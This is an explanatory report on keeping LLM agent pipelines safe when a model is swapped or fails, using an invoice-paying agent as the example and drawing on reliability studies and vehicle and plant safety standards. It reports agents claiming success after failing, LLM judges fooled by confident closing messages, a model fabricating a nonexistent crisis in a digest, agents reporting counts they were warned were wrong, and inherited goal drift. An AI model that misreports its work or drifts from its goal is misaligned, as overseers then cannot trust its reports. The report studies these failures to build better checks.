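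The audit also can't reliably show whether a particular answer came from a substitute, because the genuine model sometimes writes something odd and a substitute often writes something ordinary. An operator who learned that a provider had probably used a substitute for 10% of the answers would still not know which invoices to recheck, and the agent might already have paid all 200.

The operator also cannot assume that a complete swap is easier to catch. Mei and colleagues tested substitution rates only up to 25%. Their temperature step removes shifts that affect the whole batch, so it might hide part of the difference if every answer came from the substitute. An audit seems more useful for deciding whether to keep using a provider than for stopping a payment.

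### Why the agent may not notice

For a batch already in progress, the harness has to detect changes from individual outputs. The pipeline's checking model already reads each record, but experiments on how agents respond to faulty tools give some reason to doubt that it would notice the extractor getting worse.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files in a simulated environment. In most trials, one tool call went wrong. Sometimes the agent got an error message because the tool had timed out, disappeared or changed the name of a parameter. Other times the call appeared to succeed but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, excluding those where the planned fault never occurred.

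Agents treated 91.3% of the explicit errors as problems, but only 58.8% of the wrong values. They reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the call had worked, so the 58.8% probably overstates how often they recognised a wrong value. The three kinds of error message produced nearly identical rates, which suggests that agents mostly react to the message itself.

Asking agents to check every result did not help. They treated 60.6% of the wrong values as problems without the instruction and 59.6% with it, though Kraishan tried only one wording on one pair of models. Models that reason at length before they answer noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action more often but recovered no more often. This comparison covered only three pairs of models, and all six are well behind the best models of late 2026.

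These were tool faults, and no model changed during a trial. The finding applies best to the swapped extractor, because its record reaches the checking model much as a tool's answer reaches an agent, in the usual format and with no error message. The invoice error may be even harder to catch. If sales tax is 20%, an extractor that returns the subtotal instead of the total is about 17% too low, a smaller error than in any of the experiment's altered numbers. But a weak extractor will probably repeat its mistakes, which gives the checker more chances to notice them. We can infer much less from the experiment about a swapped planner, which would have to notice a decline in its own reasoning.

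Agents that received a wrong value left the environment in the right state nearly as often as agents in fault-free trials, partly because they often only read the value and repeated it in their report. The invoice agent would not have that protection because it puts the value into a payment.

The agent's final report is also a poor guide. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that reported success when the records showed they had failed. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, these false reports made up 45% and 48% of failures, respectively. They made up only 3% in a telecom simulation, where the customer could check the result independently. This suggests that independent checks help, but only one simulation allowed them, and it may have differed in other ways.

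Language model judges, which many operators would add to check an agent's work, did not reliably detect false successes in Advani's tests. Advani tried five judges with several prompts and measured how often they rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would give 50%, and no judge passed 65%, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

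A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better, at about 83% on unfamiliar tasks. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, against 13% for the best judge. It also worked on models it had not seen in training, which is useful if the model is likely to be swapped. But half of its flags were false alarms. An operator might accept that if a person reviewed the flagged runs, but if every flag halted the pipeline, half of the halts would be unnecessary.

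*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in systems with several agents. About 75% of the recorded failures raised no explicit error, and judges given the same evidence often disagreed about what had gone wrong.

### Silent failures in a working system

Most of this evidence comes from simulations. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that had been running since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and models from eight providers. Over eight weeks, it had 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked healthy. This resembles *gray failure* in cloud systems, where a component deteriorates while its monitors report no problem, but a language model can also turn the failure into a convincing story.

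In one case, a malformed character in scraped text caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake put the error messages into the store that the next model read for research notes. That model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the assistant sent it to the user as a routine digest. No alarm went off because the later steps had all succeeded. The most important part of the fix was to send diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

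In another incident, the model call for a weekly review failed, and a simple fallback program sent leftover headings as if they were the review. The status file still recorded that a language model had written it. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. The operator had written this false label into the system, so operators who audit the provider's labels should also check their own.

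The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. In the shortest case, a file the agent had written switched the system into a mode that removed the whole text of every reply. In the longest, backups to an external drive kept failing because the operating system denied access. The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. A harness could make the same mistake by treating a missing model name as a match.

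People found about 70% of the failures by reading what the assistant had sent them. The 4,286 automated tests found almost none, partly because Wu counted only failures that the tests had missed. Wu later added a model that reviewed the previous day's output. It found some real faults, including a fabrication, but also reported one that didn't exist.

The percentages may not apply to other systems. Wu studied only one system, and Wu and an AI collaborator, who operated it, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Wu may also read the output more attentively than most users would. The study could only include failures that someone eventually found, so it may be missing those that went undetected longest.

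For the invoice pipeline, reading the output is a useful backup but a poor main defence. A clerk who reads a sample of the records each week might well notice that the extractor had got worse, but only after several batches of payments.

### Checks that the harness enforces

The harness can check some results without interpreting them. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) presents SilentGuard, which tests *invariants*, properties that any correct result must have. It targets data services that ignore part of a request but still report success. Of the 15 public research services examined, 11 failed silently in response to at least one plausible mistake in a request, and one service returned a count 691 times too high.

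Their main invariant concerns counts. Say an agent asks a catalogue how many samples have passed quality control and come from tumours. The harness sends two more queries, one for samples that passed and do *not* come from tumours, and one for all samples that passed. Every sample that passed belongs in exactly one of the first two groups, so the counts must satisfy

$$N + M = T$$

where $N$ is the count the agent asked for, $M$ is the count with the tumour condition reversed, and $T$ is the count without that condition. To take some invented figures, suppose 250 samples passed and 90 of them come from tumours. A working service returns 90, 160 and 250, and the sum is right. A service that ignores the tumour condition returns 250 all three times, and 250 + 250 is not 250. The harness now has proof that something is wrong, although 250 on its own looked perfectly reasonable. It repeats the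 test for each condition in the request, so a request with three conditions takes six extra queries.

If a result fails the check, the harness tries once more. If it fails again, the harness removes the count from the response and tells the agent that the value failed. It then accepts only a count that has passed. After rejecting two other answers, it responds on the agent's behalf that the count cannot be determined.

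Dip and colleagues tested this on seven open models with a catalogue of 400 records. They built the faults into the catalogue so that asking again gave the same wrong number. Without a guard, 74.0% of the answers were wrong. When the harness ran the check but only warned the agent, 70.1% were still wrong. When the harness withheld the value, 1.7% were wrong. The table compares several arrangements, including some that use another language model as a judge.

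| Arrangement, with a fault present | Wrong | Correct | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Judge without the check's results, can block | 70.8% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Judge with the check's results, only advises | 71.2% | 17.4% | 11.4% |
| Judge with the check's results, can block | 6.1% | 3.5% | 90.4% |
| Warning, and permission to give no count | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
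| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

A judge that could block but had no evidence achieved almost nothing, because it had no grounds to object to a plausible wrong count. A judge with the evidence flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but when it could only advise, agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those cases. The agents had noticed the warnings, since their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after one from the harness, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. They still gave a number, perhaps because the task called for one. Allowing them to give no count helped a great deal on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

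That variation matters when one model replaces another. Dip and colleagues also tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. With a warning, Sol gave a wrong answer in 11.3% of the faulty runs and Luna in 63.2%. An operator who had tested warnings on Sol could reasonably conclude that they worked, then lose most of the protection if Luna took over. A warning works only if the model acts on it, so its effect can change when the model does. With SilentGuard, the rate of wrong answers was no higher than 1.4% for any of the three.

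The harness also has to hide a count that fails the check. In a variant that left the failed count visible but accepted only counts that had passed, the seven open models still gave 8.8% wrong answers on average, partly because agents kept trying other queries until one passed.

Most of the gain comes from abstaining. With a fault present, correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, so SilentGuard also prevented some answers that would have been right. When the catalogue worked, 84.9% of answers were correct with or without SilentGuard. If a quarter of the calls were faulty, an unguarded agent would answer 90% of the tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, it would answer 67% and get 3.3% of those wrong. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one, but it probably is for payments.

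Agents could recover when the check identified what to fix. In tests on nine real services, Dip and colleagues gave the agents documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard rejected the unknown name before the request ran, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%.

Automatic repair was riskier. In another variant, when a count failed, the harness recalculated it by a different method. This did well on the faults it was built for, but on six new kinds of fault it returned 102 wrong answers in 216 tasks, 49 of them marked as verified. On the same tasks, SilentGuard returned 53 wrong answers, all from faults that its check could not detect. It cut the share of wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%, a worse result than on familiar faults.

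An invoice pipeline can't use the count identity, but its harness can check that the figures add up if the extractor returns the subtotal, the tax and any other charges or deductions along with the amount due. An extractor that puts the subtotal in place of the total would fail this check. One that misses the line deducting a deposit might pass, because the remaining figures could still be consistent. To catch that mistake, the harness would need evidence from outside the invoice, such as the company's own record of deposits.

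The arithmetic check can also fail on a correct record, for example if an invoice has an unusual discount. When a check might be mistaken, Dip and colleagues only warn the agent. For payments, it seems better to hold the invoice for the clerk. A false alarm would then cause a short delay, while a warning would leave the decision to a model that may well pay anyway.

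## What a replacement model inherits from the model before it

The harness resends the conversation with every request, so a replacement model receives much the same material as the first model and has to continue from replies it didn't write.

Some of the first model's work may be missing, such as its private reasoning about why an invoice looked odd or a tool call it was halfway through. The text that the replacement inherits also carries habits and assumptions that nobody wrote as instructions. If the first extractor always put the day before the month, the second will probably do the same. If the first treated two suppliers with similar names as one company, the second may assume that somebody had checked.

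A replacement extractor inherits little beyond its instructions if each PDF comes in a fresh request, but every earlier record if the whole batch is read in a single conversation. A replacement planner has to work from the old planner's plan.

### What Anthropic's API keeps and drops

Recent Claude models reason before they answer. The API returns this reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the harness sends back with the next request, as Anthropic explains to its API users. But each model can read only some other models' blocks, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. If the new model can't read a block, the API leaves it out and the request still succeeds. After a classifier refusal, the fallback model can see what the refusing model said and did in earlier turns but not its reasoning, because none of the permitted fallback models can read that model's blocks.

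Some pairs of models can share reasoning in only one direction. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a conversation on the Claude API keeps its reasoning when it moves from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 but loses it when it moves from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5. Downgrading from Fable 5.2 therefore loses information, but switching back later does not. The API's response lists the thinking blocks it dropped, so the harness can at least record the loss.

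The loss is temporary if the harness leaves the stored conversation unchanged, because the original model can read its earlier reasoning again when it returns. However, each thinking block depends on everything before it. If the harness edits an earlier message, the API either rejects the request or drops the affected blocks, depending on a setting. A harness that shortens old messages to save money could easily trigger this.

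A refusal partway through a streamed answer is harder to hand off, because the fallback model receives only that answer's unfinished text. Anthropic tells developers which parts of the unfinished answer to send back on the next turn.

| Part of the unfinished answer | Does the fallback model receive it? | What to do on the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes | Keep |
| Private reasoning | No | Drop |
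| Call to a tool that the harness runs | No | Drop |
| Call to a tool that Anthropic runs | No | Keep only if its result is there too |

The harness should also keep the `fallback` block where it appeared, because the API uses its position to check the reasoning around it.

These rules could cause a double payment if the harness runs tool calls as soon as they appear in the stream. Suppose the first model requests a payment, the harness sends the money at once, and a classifier then stops the answer. The fallback model never receives the payment request, and the harness drops it from later turns as instructed. The fallback model may well request the same payment again. The harness should wait for the complete answer before it runs anything irreversible.

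Without streaming, the API discards the unfinished answer before it reaches the harness, so the harness can't act on it. Turning streaming off is probably the better choice for an agent that makes payments.

### When the history does not arrive

A replacement may also receive far less than the full conversation. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, tested this with 150 synthetic conversations. In each one, the user gives a fact, such as a name or a date, in the first message, then talks about other things and finally asks for the fact. At that last question, they simulated a failure of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and sent the request to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. They ran all the conversations five times, for 750 simulated failures.

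The replacement recalled the fact in 744 cases when the gateway forwarded the whole conversation, and in none when the gateway forwarded only the user's last message.

The zero is unsurprising, because the researchers built the comparison system to discard the history. They call this standard industry practice, but their own description of existing gateways casts doubt on that. They report that LiteLLM and Portkey send the same request to the next provider, and a request in the usual format contains the whole conversation. Total loss seems more likely if a gateway trims requests, or if only the failed provider had stored the conversation. Both researchers work at Metriqual, which sells a routing product that preserves history, so they have an interest in making the problem look common.

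The 744 successes are more informative, because they suggest that one company's model can usually find a fact in a conversation that a competitor's model conducted, at least when the conversation has no more than 11 messages. In the six failures, the replacement had the full history but left out a detail, such as the day in a date, which would matter for an invoice's due date.

Pandey and Singh also found a more worrying fault by accident. With 100 conversations running at once, an early version of their test software mixed up the histories, and recall fell to about 28%. They traced this to parallel requests changing a shared store. In an invoice pipeline, a similar bug could give the replacement model another supplier's bank details, so the harness should check that a forwarded history belongs to the right job.

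### How one model's text affects another's answers

Even a complete history can change how well the replacement model works. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, using nine models, including several from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For every ordered pair of models, model $A$ wrote all the replies except the last, and model $B$ wrote the last one.

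The study used 200 conversations, or episodes, from each of two benchmarks. In CoQA, the model answers a series of ten questions about a passage. In Multi-IF, the user adds requirements over three turns, such as a length limit or a required keyword, and the model succeeds only if it meets all of them.

The switch effect is the average difference between $B$'s score after $A$'s replies and its score after its own:

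$$\Delta_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}\left[s_{A \to B}(e) - s_{B \to B}(e)\right]$$

Here $s_{A \to B}(e)$ is the score on episode $e$ when $A$ starts and $B$ finishes, $s_{B \to B}(e)$ is the score when $B$ does everything, and $n$ is the number of episodes. A negative value means $A$'s text made $B$ perform worse. If the value is positive, $B$ benefited from $A$'s start, but the result may still be worse than if $A$ had finished the job.

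On Multi-IF, switching models changed scores by about −8 to +13 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell furthest below its own baseline when it took over from GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest model in the test. GPT-5-nano gained the most when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 72 pairs of different models, 18 showed a statistically significant effect on Multi-IF and 16 did on CoQA. Chance alone would produce about four on each benchmark.

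On Multi-IF, 16 of the 18 significant effects of these swaps were improvements, although 13 of those came from two receiving models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the improvement comes from the first model, because the score also depends on how well it handled the earlier turns. The direction of the swap also mattered, since Gemini 3 Flash lost 6 points when it took over from GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini lost almost nothing in the reverse swap.

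The CoQA effects were smaller, at most about 4 points, but they are more relevant to an extractor. The passage stayed in the conversation, so the second model could have reread it. Khraishi and colleagues think the model sometimes treated the earlier answers as settled and stayed consistent with them. An extractor might do the same with an earlier model's reading of an invoice, even when the PDF is in its context.

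Testing every pair of models soon becomes expensive, so they also tried to explain each effect with one number for each model in each role:

$$\Delta_{A \to B} = \mu + \alpha_A + \beta_B + \epsilon_{A,B}$$

The overall average is $\mu$. The *prefix influence* $\alpha_A$ measures how much model $A$'s text tends to help or harm whichever model comes next. The *suffix susceptibility* $\beta_B$ measures how model $B$ tends to respond to another model's text, and is positive if $B$ usually improves. The remainder, $\epsilon_{A,B}$, is specific to the pair. This simple statistical model explained 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF.

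An operator could use these numbers to decide which pairs to test more thoroughly, but probably shouldn't carry them over between tasks. Prefix influence on one benchmark correlated with influence on the other at about 0.6. For susceptibility, the correlation was only about 0.2, so a model that continues other models' work well on one task may do it badly on the next.

In all of these tests, the second model wrote only the final turn and used no tools. An agent that changes models halfway through a batch may have dozens of steps left. The effect could fade as the new model adds its own text, or grow as it builds on a mistake.

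### Habits that carry over into longer jobs

In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect over more steps. Their agents worked through sequences of related tasks in shopping, travel planning and web search, with each task in a separate session. In shopping, for example, an agent had to buy six compatible products on a shared budget. The researchers switched the model between sessions, about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the sequence.

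The new model tended to copy the old one's way of working. In the shopping tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-4B normally used about four words per search, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B used about eight. After inheriting the larger model's history, the small model moved 94% of the way to the larger one's average. The larger model moved 85% of the way to the small one's average after inheriting its history. It also mentioned checking its work about as rarely as the small model did.

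A worse history also contains more failed tasks, which could explain why the larger model did badly after taking over from the smaller one. To check, Choi and colleagues looked only at cases where both models had succeeded and failed on the same earlier tasks. In shopping, the larger model's loss from inheriting the smaller model's history shrank from 33.4 points to 14.5. This suggests that the smaller model's habits cause some of the loss, though the histories still differed in other ways.

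They then compared giving the new model the full history, the history without the old model's reasoning, and a summary of each session. The table shows the average percentage of remaining tasks that the new model completed, and its score when it had done the whole sequence itself.

| Swap | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summary | New model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 | 12.2 |
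| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 | 49.8 |

On average, the weaker model did best when it received the stronger model's full history. The stronger models did best with a summary of the weaker model's history, but still did worse than when they worked alone. Results varied widely between tasks. When a weaker Qwen model replaced a stronger one, it scored 47.5 with the full history and 10.7 with the summary in shopping, but 12.3 and 11.7 in web search.

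The "reasoning removed" column is a bad sign for a Claude fallback, which also loses the first model's private reasoning. But Qwen3.5-4B is a very small model that may depend heavily on examples. The researchers couldn't run the same test on Claude, GPT or Gemini because those models' standard APIs don't return their raw reasoning.

### Swaps in the middle of a coding task

Stronger commercial models show a similar pattern when the model is swapped partway through a task. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) reports 58,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software problems. The runs paired Claude Opus 4.7 with the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol with the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. The edited files stayed in place after every swap, so the only thing that changed was the record of how the first model had worked.

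When Haiku took over from Opus, it solved 65.6% of the problems with the full record and 60.9% with only the files. When Luna took over from Sol, it solved 81.0% with the full record and 75.4% with only the files. The full record lowered the scores when the order was reversed. Opus solved 69.2% with Haiku's record and 72.4% without it, and Sol solved 67.5% with Luna's record and 79.7% without it. Opus and Sol did better still when they worked alone from the start, solving 79.2% and 83.7%.

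Starting over can therefore make more sense than repairing the weaker model's work. For the Claude pair, discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus cost $0.90 per problem on average, including the discarded work, while continuing from Haiku's full record cost $1.61. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised its success rate by only about one point.

Qwen3.5-4B had lost about half its score when given a summary, but Ganz and colleagues found that a summary worked about as well as the full record in a downgrade. A more capable replacement may need fewer examples to follow. The harm from a weaker model's history also varied with the task. On a set of web research questions, Sol recovered almost all of its advantage over Luna despite inheriting Luna's full record, perhaps because the search results were still useful.

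Giving the replacement only the current files is a poor default, even between models of similar strength. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding agents at 181 points and had other agents finish the work. When one copy of a Qwen model took over from another with only the files, the median run took 99 recorded actions and tool results. That fell to 41 with the full record and 53 with a summary. The share of problems solved rose less, from 46.4% to 52.5% with the full record, so most of the benefit came from not repeating work.

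### A rule for the downgrade and the return

These experiments support treating a switch to a weaker model differently from a switch back to the stronger one. When a weaker model takes over, the harness should give it the stronger model's full history, including the reasoning if the provider allows it. When the stronger model returns, the harness should give it its own earlier work unchanged, with a summary of what the weaker model did in between.

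Choi and colleagues tested this as a method called DASH, short for Direction- and Authorship-aware Summarization of History. They switched back and forth between a weaker and a stronger model three times in each sequence. DASH beat the full history in all 16 combinations of models, tasks and starting order. It beat a simpler method, which also summarised the stronger model's work at each return, in 11 of the 16. On the shopping task, when Qwen3.5-27B started and alternated with Qwen3.5-4B, DASH scored 50.3%, against 45.6% for the full history and 39.5% for the simpler method.

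Which model is stronger depends on the task. Google's Gemma-4-31B did slightly better than Qwen3.5-27B at shopping and much worse at travel planning. When Qwen took over from Gemma, it did better with the full history for shopping and far better with the summary for travel. An operator should therefore rank the models by their results on its own invoices rather than by their reputation.

When the stronger model takes the task back, it may also inherit the weaker model's goal drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models in a simulated stock-trading task mostly kept to their original goal under pressure, but often drifted from it after receiving the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this. If the weaker planner had begun to favour clearing the batch over checking the amounts, the stronger one might do the same.

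The summary should record facts and open questions without presenting the weaker model's conclusions as correct. The structured notes that KC and Budathoki tested include what changed, what the agent checked, what remains uncertain and what may need undoing. They also instructed the new agent to verify the notes before relying on them. For invoices, the summary could list which payments went out and which amounts came from the weaker extractor. The stronger extractor can then reread the PDFs of the unpaid invoices, since the summary would repeat any wrong amounts.

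Anthropic's simpler advice is to keep sending the whole conversation after a switch. This avoids errors and protects the stored reasoning, but it also gives the returning model all of the weaker model's habits. The two approaches can probably coexist. The original model's reasoning before the downgrade precedes the weaker model's work in the conversation, so replacing that work with a summary should leave the reasoning readable. The harness must then keep the summary unchanged, because any later reasoning will depend on it.

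The harness also has to control when the pipeline returns to the original model. Anthropic's automatic routing may try that model again at any time, which leaves no chance to write a summary first.

The rule is still tentative. Choi and colleagues used mostly small open models, ran each test once, and changed models only between sessions. Ganz and colleagues tested larger models in the middle of a task, but mainly on coding. Neither study involved payments, so an operator needs to test the rule on its own work.

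### How to run a handoff regression

Khraishi and colleagues propose a *handoff regression*, in which the operator replays real histories through a possible replacement before relying on it. A company could use this test to turn an ordinary backup model into a qualified fallback.

The operator first collects finished jobs whose correct results it knows, such as old batches that the accounts clerk has reconciled with the bank. It cuts each job's history at several points where a swap could happen, including just before a payment and partway through a difficult invoice. The replay needs a simulated payment tool so it can't send real money.

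Each candidate then finishes the job from every cut point. It should receive the history as it would in live use, which for a Claude fallback means without the original model's private reasoning. If the operator plans to use summaries, the test should include them too.

For comparison, the operator runs the same jobs twice more, once with the original model doing everything and once with the candidate doing everything. Suppose the original model handles 98% of invoices correctly, the candidate alone handles 95%, and the candidate handles 91% after taking over. The switch effect is then −4 points, and the swap lowers accuracy by 7 points in total. If the operator had tested the candidate only on fresh batches, it would have expected a drop of only 3 points.

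If the switch effect is negative, the operator should consider changing what the replacement receives or having it start the unfinished invoices afresh. If the replacement does badly even when it works alone, a better summary is unlikely to make it safe. The operator should also test the reverse switch, with the original model returning after the replacement has done part of the batch.

The number of histories limits how small an effect the test can detect. In the experiment by Khraishi and colleagues, which used 200 episodes per benchmark, no effect smaller than about 5 points reached significance on Multi-IF. A test for payments must detect much smaller effects. A replacement that made no errors in 200 independent replays could still have a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. An operator that pays thousands of invoices a month would need many more replays,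 and should count wrong payments separately from harmless mistakes such as a misspelled street name.

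## When vehicles and industrial plants stop, and when they keep running

Car makers and chemical plants have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. When a sensor or controller fails during operation, the machine must stop, continue with reduced function, or hand control to a person. Engineers in these industries have exact terms for these options, time limits for each stage, and ways of counting both needless and missed stops. They also have accident reports, including some about stops that went wrong.

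### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

All of these terms depend on the concept of a safe state, in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) use a taxonomy for cars that describes what happens to the system's function after a fault.

| Term | Function after the fault | Safe state maintained? |
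|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Continues at full performance | Yes |
| Fail-degraded | Continues below normal performance | Yes |
| Fail-safe | Ends, and the system moves to a well-defined condition | Yes |
| Fail-unsafe | May continue or end | No |

Each term describes the response to a particular fault or combination of faults, so several can apply to one system. The invoice pipeline is fail-safe against a rate limit if the harness catches the error and halts properly, but fail-unsafe against an unlabelled swap if it keeps paying wrong amounts. Getting most payments right does not make it fail-degraded. The software engineer's term "graceful degradation" doesn't exclude such a case, which is a good reason to prefer the stricter terms when money is involved.

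SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines a *minimal risk condition* as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the driving system brings the car when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. The purpose is to reduce the risk of a crash, but the definition sets no upper limit on the risk that remains. A car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in fog could satisfy it. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, despite the name.

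A *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the driving that brings a vehicle to this condition, and it can also be dangerous. In earlier work, some of the researchers from the Brettin study simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line, with another car behind it. Under their assumptions about braking and reaction times, the manoeuvre was unsafe.

Brettin and colleagues give a harder example. An automated car reaches roadworks that its software can't handle, so a remote driver steers it through, but the connection drops halfway. The remote driver can no longer stop the car well, and neither can the software, because the car is outside the conditions its engineers designed it for. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where the car can reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself, using a system built for that purpose.

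Nobody can guarantee a mobile connection, so their proposal bases the safety case on the stop, which the manufacturer controls. Similarly, an agent's operator can't make a provider keep a model available, but it can prevent the agent from starting any step that the harness couldn't end safely without the model.

### How long a fault can wait

The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 gives the engineer a deadline. The *fault tolerant time interval* is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event, assuming that no safety mechanism steps in. The car must detect the fault and react to it before that time runs out:

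$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{react}} < t_{\text{tolerance}}$$

Here $t_{\text{detect}}$ runs from the fault to its detection, and $t_{\text{react}}$ from detection to a safe state. If the car can't reach a safe state in time, it can enter *emergency operation*, a mode that keeps the risk acceptable for a limited period. The standard requires engineers to specify how long that period may last.

Suppose a car's power steering has two independent circuits and one fails. The other can still steer the car, so stopping dead on a motorway would be foolish. Instead, the car warns the driver, limits its speed, and allows enough time to leave the road. The car may drive normally during that time, but the time is limited because there is no longer a backup, and the longer the car is driven, the more likely the second circuit is to fail.

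For the invoice pipeline, the tolerance time runs from the swap to the first wrong payment. If the harness pays each invoice as soon as the checker passes it, that could be well under a minute. Comparing the model's name with the requested one is fast enough, but a statistical audit of the provider and a weekly sample are both too slow. Unlike the designer of a steering system, the operator can lengthen the tolerance time by having the harness hold every payment for an hour.

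*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets numerical requirements for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without driver input, on roads that exclude pedestrians and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. If the system detects a failure that stops it from meeting the regulation, it must immediately issue a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over.

| Stage | What the car must do |
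|---|---|
| Demand begins | Give a visual warning and an audible or tactile one; keep driving, slowing if necessary |
| Within 4 seconds | Make the warning more urgent |
| No response, after at least 10 seconds | Begin a minimal risk manoeuvre with the hazard lights on |
| During the manoeuvre | Aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s² |
| Standstill | Switch the system off and stay put until a person moves the car |

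At 130 km/h, a car that keeps its speed for the full 10 seconds travels about 360 metres. Braking at 4.0 m/s² then takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres. The regulation therefore allows a car with a known fault to travel half a kilometre before it stops. This makes sense only because a sudden stop on a motorway is dangerous and a distracted driver needs time to take over.

As an exception, the car may start the manoeuvre at once after a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit. The manufacturer must declare beforehand which failures count as severe. If a handover to the driver is foreseeable, for example at a motorway exit, the system must warn the driver early enough that the car could still stop before getting there. A pipeline operator could likewise finish or halt long jobs before a provider's announced retirement date.

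The regulation also allows the system to drive above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so that it can reach the hard shoulder instead of stopping in traffic. After the manoeuvre, the driver must restart the engine before reactivating the system.

### How a plant decides to shut down

Industrial plants usually separate the equipment that runs a process from the equipment that shuts it down. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants such as refineries. A typical safety function has a sensor, a logic unit and a device that acts on the process, such as a valve. On a fuel tank, the sensor detects that the level is too high, the logic unit triggers a *trip* (an automatic shutdown), and the valve cuts off the incoming fuel.

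Many of these functions are *de-energise to trip*. An electrical signal holds a valve open against a spring, which closes it when the signal stops. A cut cable, a blown fuse or a power failure therefore shuts the valve even if the logic unit is dead. A harness that blocks payments unless it receives a valid model name works on the same principle.

The principle only works if the unpowered condition is the safe one. A fire pump has to start when needed, so cutting its power would not help. Such systems need reliable backup power and frequent tests instead.

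A sensor can fail to detect that the tank is too full, which causes a missed trip, or report a high level when there is none, which causes a spurious trip. Plants often install several sensors and use voting to decide when to trip. In a two-out-of-three (2oo3) arrangement, the plant trips when at least two of the three sensors detect a high level. With 1oo2, either of two sensors can trip the plant, and with 2oo2 both must agree.

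Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, uses the standard approximations for missed trips. For a single sensor, the average probability that it won't respond when needed is

$$P_{1oo1} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda T$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices and $T$ is the time between tests. The factor of one half is there because a failure that occurs at a random moment stays hidden, on average, for half the interval. If the sensors fail independently, the other arrangements follow from this:

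$$P_{1oo2} \approx \tfrac{4}{3}P_{1oo1}^2 \qquad P_{2oo2} \approx 2P_{1oo1} \qquad P_{2oo3} \approx 4P_{1oo1}^2$$

A 1oo2 arrangement misses a trip only if both sensors have failed. The factor of 4/3 arises because both are most likely to have failed towards the end of the interval, so the average of the squared failure probability is larger than the square of the average probability. A 2oo2 arrangement misses a trip if either sensor has failed. A 2oo3 arrangement misses a trip if both sensors in any of the three possible pairs have failed, which gives three times the 1oo2 figure.

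For spurious trips, let $\lambda_s$ be the rate at which one sensor raises a false alarm and $R$ the average time to repair it. The approximate rates are

$$S_{1oo1} \approx \lambda_s \qquad S_{1oo2} \approx 2\lambda_s \qquad S_{2oo2} \approx 2\lambda_s^2R \qquad S_{2oo3} \approx 6\lambda_s^2R$$

In the last two, a second sensor has to raise a false alarm while the first is still waiting for repair. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* adds that formulas of this kind assume repairs are quick compared with the time between failures, and that someone learns of every false alarm, even one from a single sensor that doesn't trip the plant.

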